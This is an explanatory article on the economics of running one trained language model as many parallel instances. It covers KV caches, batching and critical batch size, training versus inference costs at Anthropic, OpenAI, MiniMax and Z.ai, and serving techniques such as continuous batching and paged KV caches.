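# The economics of running one trained AI model as many parallel copies

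## What is a copy of a trained model?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a computer program that produces text. Making a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, while answering one question takes a share of a few dozen chips for some seconds. A company therefore pays to make the model once, then runs the same model for a great many conversations in parallel. The cost of running those conversations depends on what they share inside the machine and what each one requires separately.

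### Weights, and why they stay fixed

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, up to trillions of them. To produce text, a computer converts the input into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same question.

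Training is the computation that sets the weights, which start out random. The computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training use other signals, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, but they adjust the weights in much the same way. Eventually the company stops training, saves the weights as a file, and releases the model.

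Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Like the first half of a training step, it uses the model's weights to compute a prediction, but it doesn't then update them. A company could add the second half so that the model keeps learning from its users, but this would roughly triple the arithmetic per token. A change prompted by one user would also affect everyone else using the same weights, and the safety tests done before release would no longer cover the model in use.

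A chatbot can use a name the user gave it ten minutes earlier, even though its weights haven't changed. The name is in the conversation, and the computer processes the conversation so far whenever it produces the next word. All the text the model is given, including its own earlier output, is called the context. Products that remember things from one week to the next mostly do so by saving notes and putting them into the context of the next conversation. The weights change only when the company trains a new version and replaces the old file.

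### One request, from start to finish

The computation runs on AI chips, most of them made by Nvidia. Each chip has units that do arithmetic and a memory that supplies them with data. Both have a maximum speed. The memory's maximum, called its bandwidth, is the number of bytes the chip can read from it each second. A data centre holds thousands of these chips in racks.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes loading Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, onto a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Anyone can download the model's trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so the weights must be split across several chips, which pass intermediate results to each other. A replica is one physical copy of the weights, however many chips hold it.

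Suppose someone pastes in a 6,000-word report and asks for a 750-word summary. That is about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which Epoch AI uses to represent ordinary use. It is a little longer than the average request in the traffic data Epoch AI draws on.

The rack first processes all 8,000 input tokens at once, a stage called prefill. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its weights for each token, 32 billion out of a trillion. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the whole input takes about 500 trillion operations, plus some more for relating the tokens to one another. At its rated speed, the rack does this in about one millisecond.

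Prefill produces the KV cache, which stays in memory. For each token, the cache holds sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Without the cache, the rack would have to reprocess the entire report for each new word of the summary. For this request the cache takes up about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token, which is thousands of times the size of the text itself.

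The rack then writes the output, a step called decode. It must do this one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the rack reads the weights and the conversation's KV cache from memory again, then adds one new entry to the cache. Reading 500 gigabytes takes 0.87 milliseconds. For a thousand tokens, these reads take 868 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond of arithmetic for an input eight times as long.

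These are best-case figures for a busy rack. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs, it estimated that the chips reached 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and 65% of their rated arithmetic speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Commercial services also divide their chips among many users. In spot checks from the spring of 2026, the leading services delivered roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second, so the person with the report would wait about 17 to 33 seconds for the full summary.

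The imbalance between the two stages greatly affects cost. If a rack has to read 500 gigabytes from memory to write one token for one person, it can use the same read to write a token for each of several hundred people. Operators therefore serve many people at once.

Once the summary is finished, the rack can keep the KV cache in case of a follow-up question or delete it to free the space. The weights have not changed. Any replica of the model can answer a follow-up, even on a different rack, if it receives the text of the conversation, because a fresh prefill rebuilds the cache.

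### Replicas and instances

People use "copy" to mean either a stored set of a model's weights or an instance, which is one running session of the model with its own conversation or task. The numbers of the two differ by a factor of hundreds. When people speak of millions of copies of an AI model at work, they almost always mean instances.

On Epoch AI's rack, total output rises as the operator adds conversations of the length above, until there are about 870 of them. The arithmetic units are then fully occupied, so more conversations only slow each other down, although the memory has room for them. At that point the rack holds one replica and runs 870 instances. Each instance has its own 280-megabyte cache, and together the caches take up about 244 gigabytes, about half the size of the weights they share. If each conversation needed its own weights, those weights would take up 435 terabytes,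 which is the memory of more than 32 such racks.

At this rate, an operator running a million conversations at once needs about 1,150 racks, each holding an identical set of weights. A million copies, counted as conversations, are therefore only about a thousand copies counted as sets of weights. The ratio depends on the length of the input. With 25,000 tokens, which is typical of AI agents that write software, the turning point drops from about 870 conversations per rack to 130, and a million conversations would need nearly 7,700 racks. The ratio also depends on the model. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of theirs, and Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi. But only a very unusual model would bring the ratio anywhere near one to one.

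Instances on the same replica share the weights in the most literal way, since they use the same bytes in the same memory. Instances on different replicas share them as two printings of a book share a text. What each instance has alone is its context and the KV cache that goes with it. (There is a partial exception. Many conversations begin with the same standing instructions from the company, and a rack can compute that stretch of the cache once and use it for all of them.)

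Instances of the same model therefore differ only in their context, apart from the random choice of tokens. An instance that has worked on somebody's accounts for an hour has text and a cache that a new instance lacks, and these are lost if nobody saves them.

### A billion users, a handful of models

The largest services now have over a billion users each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 100 million ChatGPT users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief of December 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report. Around nine in ten therefore do not pay, which a company can afford only if serving one more person costs it very little. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to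 pass 1bn* (2026). Traffic from companies that pay to use Google's models in their own software had more than quadrupled in a year, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

Very few models account for these numbers. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a help page for the app's users, lists three: Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. Since 9 October 2026, people without a paid plan have had only Flash-Lite. These are names of tiers, and Google sometimes replaces the model behind a name, so the number of distinct sets of weights in service at once could be somewhat higher. The app's low, medium and high effort settings don't add to the count, because they change how much work a model puts into an answer, not which model is used. At OpenAI, GPT-6 began to reach every tier of ChatGPT in October, as Moon reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). GPT-6 is a family of models,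 so probably a handful of models, rather than one, serve 1.2 billion people.

The number of users is a poor guide to the number of instances running at any moment. Someone who asks three short questions a week keeps an instance active for perhaps a minute of that week, while a programmer may run a dozen agents at once, each an instance with a long context.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Economists call a cost fixed if it does not depend on how much people use the product. For an AI model that is chiefly the cost of training. The marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more token, task or instance: the chip time, the electricity, the share of a rack. If training costs F, there are N users, and each costs c to serve, then the cost per user is

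F/N + c.

Suppose, hypothetically, that training a model costs a billion dollars and serving each user costs ten dollars a year. The first-year cost per user is $1,010 with a million users and $11 with a billion. A second billion users would lower it by only another 50 cents. Beyond that, the cost per user depends almost entirely on c, the yearly cost of serving each user.

Like a trained model, a film or a piece of office software has an expensive first copy and cheap later ones. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary portable drive and cost almost nothing to copy. But a film needs little from the studio once somebody has downloaded it, while every token from a model takes up time on an expensive chip, and that time adds up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training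 and about half for inference for around a billion users. The cost of training a model doesn't grow with the number of people who use it, but the company has to pay for training again with the next model.

A company pays to train a model once and then, to a large extent, runs it everywhere. This saves money in two ways: many users share one set of weights in a chip's memory, and the company trains a few models instead of hundreds. A company could keep most of the first saving without the second. If it had ten popular models, it could keep the racks for each one full, but it would pay for training ten times. Neither saving is guaranteed to last. Both depend on instances being alike and using little memory, with each adding only a modest context to weights that never change. Longer contexts make each instance use more memory, and instances that learned from their own work, each in its own weights,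 would no longer be alike. If most computing goes to running models, the cost of training may also stop being the main reason to have only a few of them.

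## How much does training cost compared with running the model?

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for experiments and training, and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Epoch AI took the figure for experiments and training from press reports of the company's projections that December, and calculated the figure for running the models from the profit margin in the same reports. Staff and all other expenses came to another $2.9 billion. Revenue was about $4.5 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent.

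These figures are enough to put real numbers into the formula for average cost:

average cost = F/n + c

As before, F is the fixed cost and c the marginal cost, while n can count people, tokens or tasks. For Anthropic the handiest unit is a dollar's worth of use at 2025 prices, because revenue then gives n directly: 4.5 billion units. Each unit cost 60 cents to serve. If everything else was fixed, F was $7.0 billion, and the average cost of a unit was

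7.0/4.5 + 0.60 = $2.16.

With twice the use and the same F, the average would have been $1.38. The company would have broken even at 17.5 billion units, where the fixed cost per unit comes down to 40 cents. (Part of F isn't truly fixed, since more customers require more sales and support staff, so the real break-even point was somewhat higher.)

Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative", and they may be too low. They rest on a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss, which includes depreciation, of more than $8 billion for the same year. If revenue was as projected, that loss implies an average cost of at least about $2.80.

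Anthropic then reached the break-even quantity within months. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter alone. It still returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, though it would have made a very large profit if its fixed costs had stayed at their 2025 level.

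One reason is that F had grown. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, most of it for research. So the company spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025. The formula treats F as a given, but a company chooses a new F for each generation of models, and Anthropic has kept choosing a bigger one.

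### Train once, deploy many

F can be spread over so much use because running the model doesn't use up its weights. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. The chips that run the model are rival, so users compete for them. Computing used for training therefore improves every instance at once, while computing used to run the model serves only the instance that gets it.

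*Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2025) bases an argument about growth on this. A company can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because training the model produces as many working copies as there are chips to run them, while years of training a surgeon produce one surgeon. The paper concludes that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that a developer with twice the computing power gets more than twice the output.

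Their derivation is short. Let T be the compute that goes into training a model, I the compute that goes into running it, and f(T, I) the amount of useful work that comes out. They make two assumptions:

- With the model fixed, doubling I doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many instances. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is some measure of how good the model is.
- A developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. If it cuts training compute by a factor of x, it can restore the old output by multiplying running compute by xᵃ, where a is some positive number.

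The second assumption has support in practice. A developer can get more out of a weaker model by having it write out longer reasoning, or by sampling many answers and selecting the best, but both take more computing when the model is used. Conversely, it can make each answer cheaper by training a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, or by training it on a larger model's outputs.

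Now set x equal to T. The second assumption then says that a model with training compute T and running compute I does as much work as a model with one unit of training compute and I × Tᵃ of running compute. By the first assumption, output is proportional to running compute, so

output = constant × I × Tᵃ.

If the developer doubles both T and I, output grows by a factor of 2 × 2ᵃ. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that a is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If a is 1, output quadruples. The table works through the article's example, with compute in units of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and a starting output of 1.

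| | Training compute | Running compute | Output | Total compute per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Twice the instances | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Twice the training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The average-cost formula applies here, with T as the fixed cost and n as output, so total compute per unit of output is T/n + 1/Tᵃ. Running more instances of the same model lowers the first term by spreading the fixed cost over more output. Training a better model raises the first term but lowers the second, which is c. The more use a developer expects, the more worthwhile extra training becomes, though how far to go depends on how the developer divides its computing between training and running the model.

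Any value of a above zero gives increasing returns, so the shaky estimate of a affects the size of the result but not its direction. With a = 0.5, doubling everything multiplies output by 2.8. The trade between training and running compute also works only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this limit matters less than it seems to, because a developer can raise T and I together and keep their ratio within the fixed band where the trade works.

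They accept that the process must end. If returns increased forever, the computing needed per token would eventually drop below a single arithmetic operation, which is impossible. So the argument supports increasing returns only for some number of doublings, after which more training stops helping with the task.

The first assumption seems to me the one that depends more on circumstances in practice. Doubling the number of instances doubles the useful work only if there is twice as much work of the same value to do and the instances don't interfere with each other. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the fall in prices that would follow if AI output doubled repeatedly.

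They also apply the argument to an economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on. A fixed share of the chips trains models, and the rest are used to make more chips. Each time the stock of chips doubles, so does the training compute, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2ᵃ. With a = 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. They call many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out. In their equations, training compute also accumulates without ever becoming outdated, whereas companies replace their models all the time.

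### What goes into the fixed cost

The quoted price of training a model usually covers only the final training run, which produces the weights the company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

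OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion, roughly, on experiments with models of various sizes, basic research, generating artificial training data, and models it trained but never released. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers try it at several sizes before committing months of chip time. Some chip time is lost because jobs crash or chips stand idle while someone looks for a bug.

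For a while, OpenAI in 2024 was the only case where anyone could estimate the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs. Then two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu compared the research compute spending in these accounts with the cost of the final runs for models each company released about a quarter later. To estimate the cost of a run, they divided its number of arithmetic operations by the speed the chips would have reached in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

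The margins of error are wide, especially for MiniMax. One model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and its run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares, though this is probably too low because the research behind those models stays in the total. The percentages are also shares of spending. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is likely higher, because chips do more arithmetic per hour in a final run than in experiments. These uncertainties don't change the main finding that three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

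Denain and Wu count both pre-training and post-training as part of the final run. The model is first pre-trained on ordinary text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. When a company releases both a base model and a version with further training, Denain and Wu count the base model only once, since the company paid for it only once.

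Staff are the other large expense. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About $1.1 billion of the 2026 figure was paid in shares. The company's computing bill for the same quarter was almost six times its personnel spending.

A company that trains a second model must pay for another final run but can reuse most of its research. Its fixed cost is R + m × t, where R is the cost of the research that all its models share, m is the number of models, and t is the cost of one final run. Using OpenAI's 2024 figures, and assigning the whole $500 million to a single run, which is a generous estimate, one model costs $5 billion, two cost $5.5 billion and ten cost $9.5 billion, less than twice the cost of one.

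This works only to the extent that the models draw on the same research. Ten language models of different sizes or specialities might share nearly all of it, while a video generator and a chatbot would share much less. Still, research is the larger part of F, and a company that has done it can add a variant for a modest sum. The cost of training is therefore a strong reason to have few developers of leading models, and a weaker reason for each developer to have few models.

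A company behind the leaders can learn from their research by reading their publications, hearing rumours, or training its own model on the outputs of theirs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers can skip experiments this way, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly avoid concluding much from three companies.

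### How spending divides between research and customers

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai also allow a comparison with Anthropic. The figures below, from Epoch AI, are in millions of dollars. They cover all of 2025 for Anthropic, the first nine months of that year for MiniMax, and the first six months for Z.ai.

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
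| Running models for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (under staff) | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

For every dollar spent serving customers, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research compute, MiniMax $3.70 and Z.ai $20. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Z.ai had to do a lot of research just to have a competitive model, and it had few paying customers to spread the cost over.

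By the same logic, serving customers should take a growing share of computing as a company grows. This happened at OpenAI, where research took a larger share in the year before the roughly even split of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) draws on media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, which would make each half about $8 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

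Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI without a similar shift. About 40% of its computing spending went to serving customers in 2025, according to the projections above. Downing reports that the share was less than a third in the first half of 2026. The earlier figure is an outside estimate and the later one comes from the company's filing, so the apparent fall may be partly due to differences in accounting. But there is no sign of a rise, even though revenue in those six months was more than three times that of all of 2025.

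Anthropic's total bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If the third-quarter bill was divided as it was in the first half, serving customers cost Anthropic less than $3.3 billion of the $9.9 billion. The bill was also unusually high for the computing it bought because, as Dina reports, about half of the money went on short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than comparable long-term ones.

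These splits leave out some use of the models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and OpenAI's computing figures presumably don't include this use. Epoch AI thinks that counting it might add 25% to OpenAI's total, or 50% at the very most. All of the addition is inference, so an even split would become 60% inference, or 67% at the upper limit. Epoch AI suggests adding about 25% for Anthropic too, which would raise the share for customers in the first half of 2026 from under a third to just under half.

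Inference for customers doesn't yet dominate computing at the leading companies. It probably took more than half of the computing behind OpenAI's models in 2025, if Microsoft's is included, and still less than half at Anthropic in early 2026. Research is a major expense at both companies.

Inference could well take most of the world's AI computing already, even if it doesn't take most of Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing, which also include the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and xAI, together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Others use the rest to develop their own models, to run models that anyone can download, and to run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

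### Inference in the research budget

So far "inference" has meant serving customers, because that is how companies keep their accounts. But a lot of what they count as research is also inference in the technical sense of running a model to produce output.

Reinforcement learning is the main case in which training involves running many copies of the model. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at programming. The developer takes a problem with an automatic test, starts many instances of the current model, and has each one attempt a solution. The chips run prefill and decode as they would for a customer, with a KV cache for every attempt. A program then tests the solutions, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The developer loads the new weights onto the racks that run the instances and starts on the next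 batch of problems. Generating artificial training data is similar, except that the text may be used to train a different model.

In reinforcement learning, generating tokens can easily take up most of the chip time. Training on a token requires about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if a developer generated each token once and trained on it once, generation would be only a quarter of the arithmetic. But chips spend much of generation waiting for data from memory. If, for illustration, they reach 30% of their rated speed when they train and 5% when they generate, generation takes twice as long as training, or two thirds of the total chip time. The share is higher still if the developer discards some of the attempts without training on them. Denain and Wu allow for the same effect in their cost estimates by assuming that chips reach 15 to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training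 and a much lower percentage in reinforcement learning.

It is therefore quite possible that running models already takes up most of the chip time at a company whose accounts show two thirds of its computing going to research. The published splits don't show whether this is the case, because they sort computing by its purpose. The savings from sharing weights depend more on what the chips are doing than on who it is for. A thousand attempts at the same programming problem can share one set of weights in memory, just as a thousand customers can. But the number of models a company can afford depends on the purpose of the computing, because computing that goes into improving a model is part of F, even if most of it consists of running instances.

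### How long a model stays in service

A model's weights don't wear out, but a better model can make them obsolete, leaving the developer little time to recover the large fixed cost of training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and was bringing GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users by October, so GPT-5.5 was the company's newest model for at most about half a year.

In the formula, n is the rate of use multiplied by the time in service. A model might cost $5 billion to develop and $500 million a month to run. If the company replaces it after six months, it will have spent $3 billion on running it, and the fixed cost of development will come to $1.67 per dollar of running cost. If the model lasts two years, that falls to 42 cents. A company that releases a new model twice a year therefore gives up much of the benefit of having a billion users, unless a good part of what it paid for remains useful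 after the model is replaced.

A good part of what a company spends on developing a model remains useful after the model is retired. The final training run produces one set of weights, which lose most of their value when the company retires them. But if OpenAI's 2024 figures are typical, that run uses only about a tenth of research compute. Much of the rest produced knowledge of which methods work, along with training data and software, all of which the next model can use. Some of this also becomes outdated quickly, but no one has a good estimate of how quickly.

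Rapid growth complicates the comparison further, because a company pays to develop a model before customers use it. Suppose a company's spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, and it now spends two dollars on research for each dollar it spends serving customers. Half a year ago, when it was developing the model it now sells, its research budget was half as large. The cost of serving customers is therefore about equal to the cost of developing the model they use. This year's accounts show research costing twice as much as serving, but today's research spending is for the next model.

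## How does batching let many users share one set of weights?

Batching means computing the next token for many instances together, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. The number of instances in the group is the batch size.

### Why each token requires the weights again

A chip can only calculate with data in a small store beside its arithmetic units. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts this store at about 50 megabytes on the H100, an Nvidia chip. Even a small model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over 300 times as much. The chip therefore brings in some of the first layer's weights, does the multiplications that use them, and overwrites them with the next ones. By the time it has worked through the last layer and produced a token, the first layer's weights have been overwritten, so it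 has to fetch them all again for the next token.

The model has to generate each user's tokens one after another, but they don't depend on any other user's tokens. Once the chip has loaded part of the first layer's weights into memory beside its arithmetic units, it can multiply them by the numbers from one conversation or from three hundred. More conversations require more arithmetic, but the chip doesn't have to read the weights again. It keeps a separate result for each conversation, so one user's text doesn't leak into another's.

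This works only for the weights. The chip still has to read each conversation's own KV cache at every step.

### The critical batch size

Erdil's simplest model leaves the KV cache out, which is reasonable when contexts are short. It describes one chip running a model that uses all its weights for every token, with five quantities:

- N is the number of weights.
- p is the number of bytes each weight takes up.
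- B is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
- C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second.
- b is the batch size.

Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds. The arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds, since each weight requires one multiplication and one addition for each instance in the batch. The chip can do both at once, by fetching the next weights while it multiplies with the current ones, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

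time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Only the second term contains b. As long as the first term is larger, adding a user takes no extra time at all. The two terms are equal when

b* = pC/2B,

and this is the critical batch size. N has cancelled out, so a model ten times as large needs no more users to reach it.

For the H100, Erdil uses 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second. Reading the small model's 16 gigabytes takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The critical batch size is about 300. Up to that size, each user gets a token every 4.8 milliseconds, or about 200 tokens a second.

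The chip costs about $2 an hour to rent, so a lone user would pay about $2.70 per million tokens. Ten users would each pay 27 cents per million, and 300 would each pay about one cent. With 600 users the price would still be about one cent, but each token would take twice as long, so an operator with that many requests does better to load a second replica on another chip. With fewer than 300 users, each user pays more without getting answers sooner.

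Real services charge more than the one-cent minimum. In the 2024 price data that Erdil cites, the fastest service on Nvidia chips charged 20 cents per million tokens for a model of this size. Part of the difference was a premium for speed, since that service delivered about 400 tokens a second.

The figure of 300 has changed little from one chip to the next. The rack of 72 newer chips in Epoch AI's example has a ratio of about 310. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, also arrives at about 300 in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. He notes that the ratio has stayed fairly stable over three generations of Nvidia chips, although arithmetic speed and bandwidth have both risen a lot. Storing weights in 8 bits also leaves b* the same on the H100, because it halves p but the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

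### Adding the context

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 shows how the context in real conversations affects batching. As before, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, and the rack holds one 500-gigabyte replica. The model adds up the work the rack does in one cycle, handling one such request from each of b users.

The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, 1 for prefill and 0.5 for decode. Reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds however many users there are, nearly all of it for the thousand decode steps. Reading the KV caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. If arithmetic and reading overlap perfectly, the cycle takes

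max(1.5b, 869 + 0.5b) milliseconds.

| Users at once | Length of cycle (ms) | Rack time per user (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 870 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 874 | 87 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 919 | 9.2 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 2.7 | 935 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1.5 | 766 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 333 |

An operator pays for the rack by the hour, so cost per user is proportional to rack time per user. That cost falls about 580-fold as the number of users rises from one to 870. Beyond that it stops falling, because each additional user needs another 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. With much longer contexts, the cost stops falling at a smaller number of users, and the minimum cost per user is higher.

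A large service has far more than 870 simultaneous users, so attracting still more would not make the existing ones any cheaper to serve.

Context also makes users slow each other down before the floor is reached, whereas in Erdil's simplest model they don't do so below the critical batch size. In this example, each user adds half a millisecond of unshared cache reading, so a user in a batch of 870 gets tokens at two thirds of the speed a lone user would.

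The speeds in the table are far above what any service delivers. Epoch AI compared its theoretical predictions with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design, on Nvidia chips. The runs come from InferenceX, a public set of benchmarks kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Predicted performance was on average five times what the runs achieved, though the predictions were more accurate for the runs with the highest total output.

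The researchers then fitted the three corrections described earlier, for arithmetic speed, bandwidth and delay per token. For a full rack using speculative decoding, which writes several tokens per reading of the weights, these corrections cut the predicted output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest runs in the data used far fewer chips than a full rack.

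The corrections also raise the number of users at which cost per user levels off. Memory bandwidth falls further short of its rating than arithmetic speed does, so it takes more users to keep the arithmetic units busy. With 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated bandwidth in the cycle formula, the leveling-off point is around 4,500 users, not 870. Sharing therefore matters more on real chips than on ideal ones, but an operator needs more users to get the full benefit.

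### Keeping the batch full

The formulas assume that there are always b users to serve, that their caches fit in memory, and that prefill and decode overlap neatly. Much of the software that serves models exists to make these assumptions roughly true.

**Continuous batching.** Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. Early serving software started a group of requests together and waited for the longest one to finish before starting the next group. Suppose one request in a group of eight needs 1,000 tokens and the other seven need 100 each. The group takes 1,000 steps, which have room for 8,000 tokens, but produces only 1,700.

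With continuous batching, the software removes finished conversations from the group after every step and admits waiting ones. The research system Orca introduced this method in 2022. According to Sisodia's survey of serving methods, *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), Orca's developers reported 36.9 times the output of an older system at similar speed. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes continuous batching as standard in all modern serving systems.

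*ROSS* (2026), a paper on simulating these systems, describes each step. An ordinary processor selects the requests, assigns memory for their caches and prepares the data. The AI chips then produce one token for each conversation, or process a piece of the input for a request that has just arrived. Meanwhile, the ordinary processor prepares a later step so the expensive chips don't wait.

Pope compares batching to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one batch waits 20 milliseconds for the next to start and another 20 for it to finish, so batching adds very little delay. The interval is roughly the time a chip takes to read its entire memory once. For Kimi's rack, that is 23 milliseconds (13.4 terabytes divided by 576 terabytes per second).

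**Paged KV caches.** A conversation can join the batch only if there is room for its cache, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer allowed, and most of it stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a method borrowed from operating systems. It divides memory into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which conversation. A conversation gets a new block only when its last one is full, so it wastes at most part of one block.

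Storing the cache in blocks let more conversations fit in memory, and output was two to four times that of the best systems of the day. Many conversations can also easily share the blocks that hold the cache for a company's standing instructions. If memory runs out, vLLM, the program that came out of this work, sets a conversation aside and later restores its cache, either from a saved copy or by computing it again.

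Processing a new request's long input takes a lot of arithmetic, and if the chips do it all at once, every other user's output stops until they finish. Chunked prefill divides the input into pieces. In each step, the chips read the weights once and use them both to generate the next token of every conversation and to process one piece of the new input. Each piece adds little time to the step because generating tokens leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

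The cycle formula above already assumes this overlap. If the rack did all the prefill first and all the decode afterwards, a cycle with 870 users would take about 2,170 milliseconds rather than 1,305. Sarathi-Serve, the system that introduced chunking in this form, served at best 5.6 times as many requests as before in its developers' tests.

The size of the pieces is a compromise. *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) models how long a step takes as a function of the number of conversations in the batch and the number of input tokens added to it. A step can take longer when either number increases, so large pieces delay everyone's next token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its own models, describes how small pieces cause almost every step to contain some prefill at moderate or large batch sizes, so users hardly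 ever get the faster steps that only write output.

For Nemotron, Nvidia stopped running prefill and decode on the same chips. One group of chips does only prefill. When it finishes an input, it sends the KV cache over the network to a second group, which does only decode. In the Kimi example, this transfer is 280 megabytes per request. The operator can then choose the number and arrangement of chips for each stage. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all serve their models this way.

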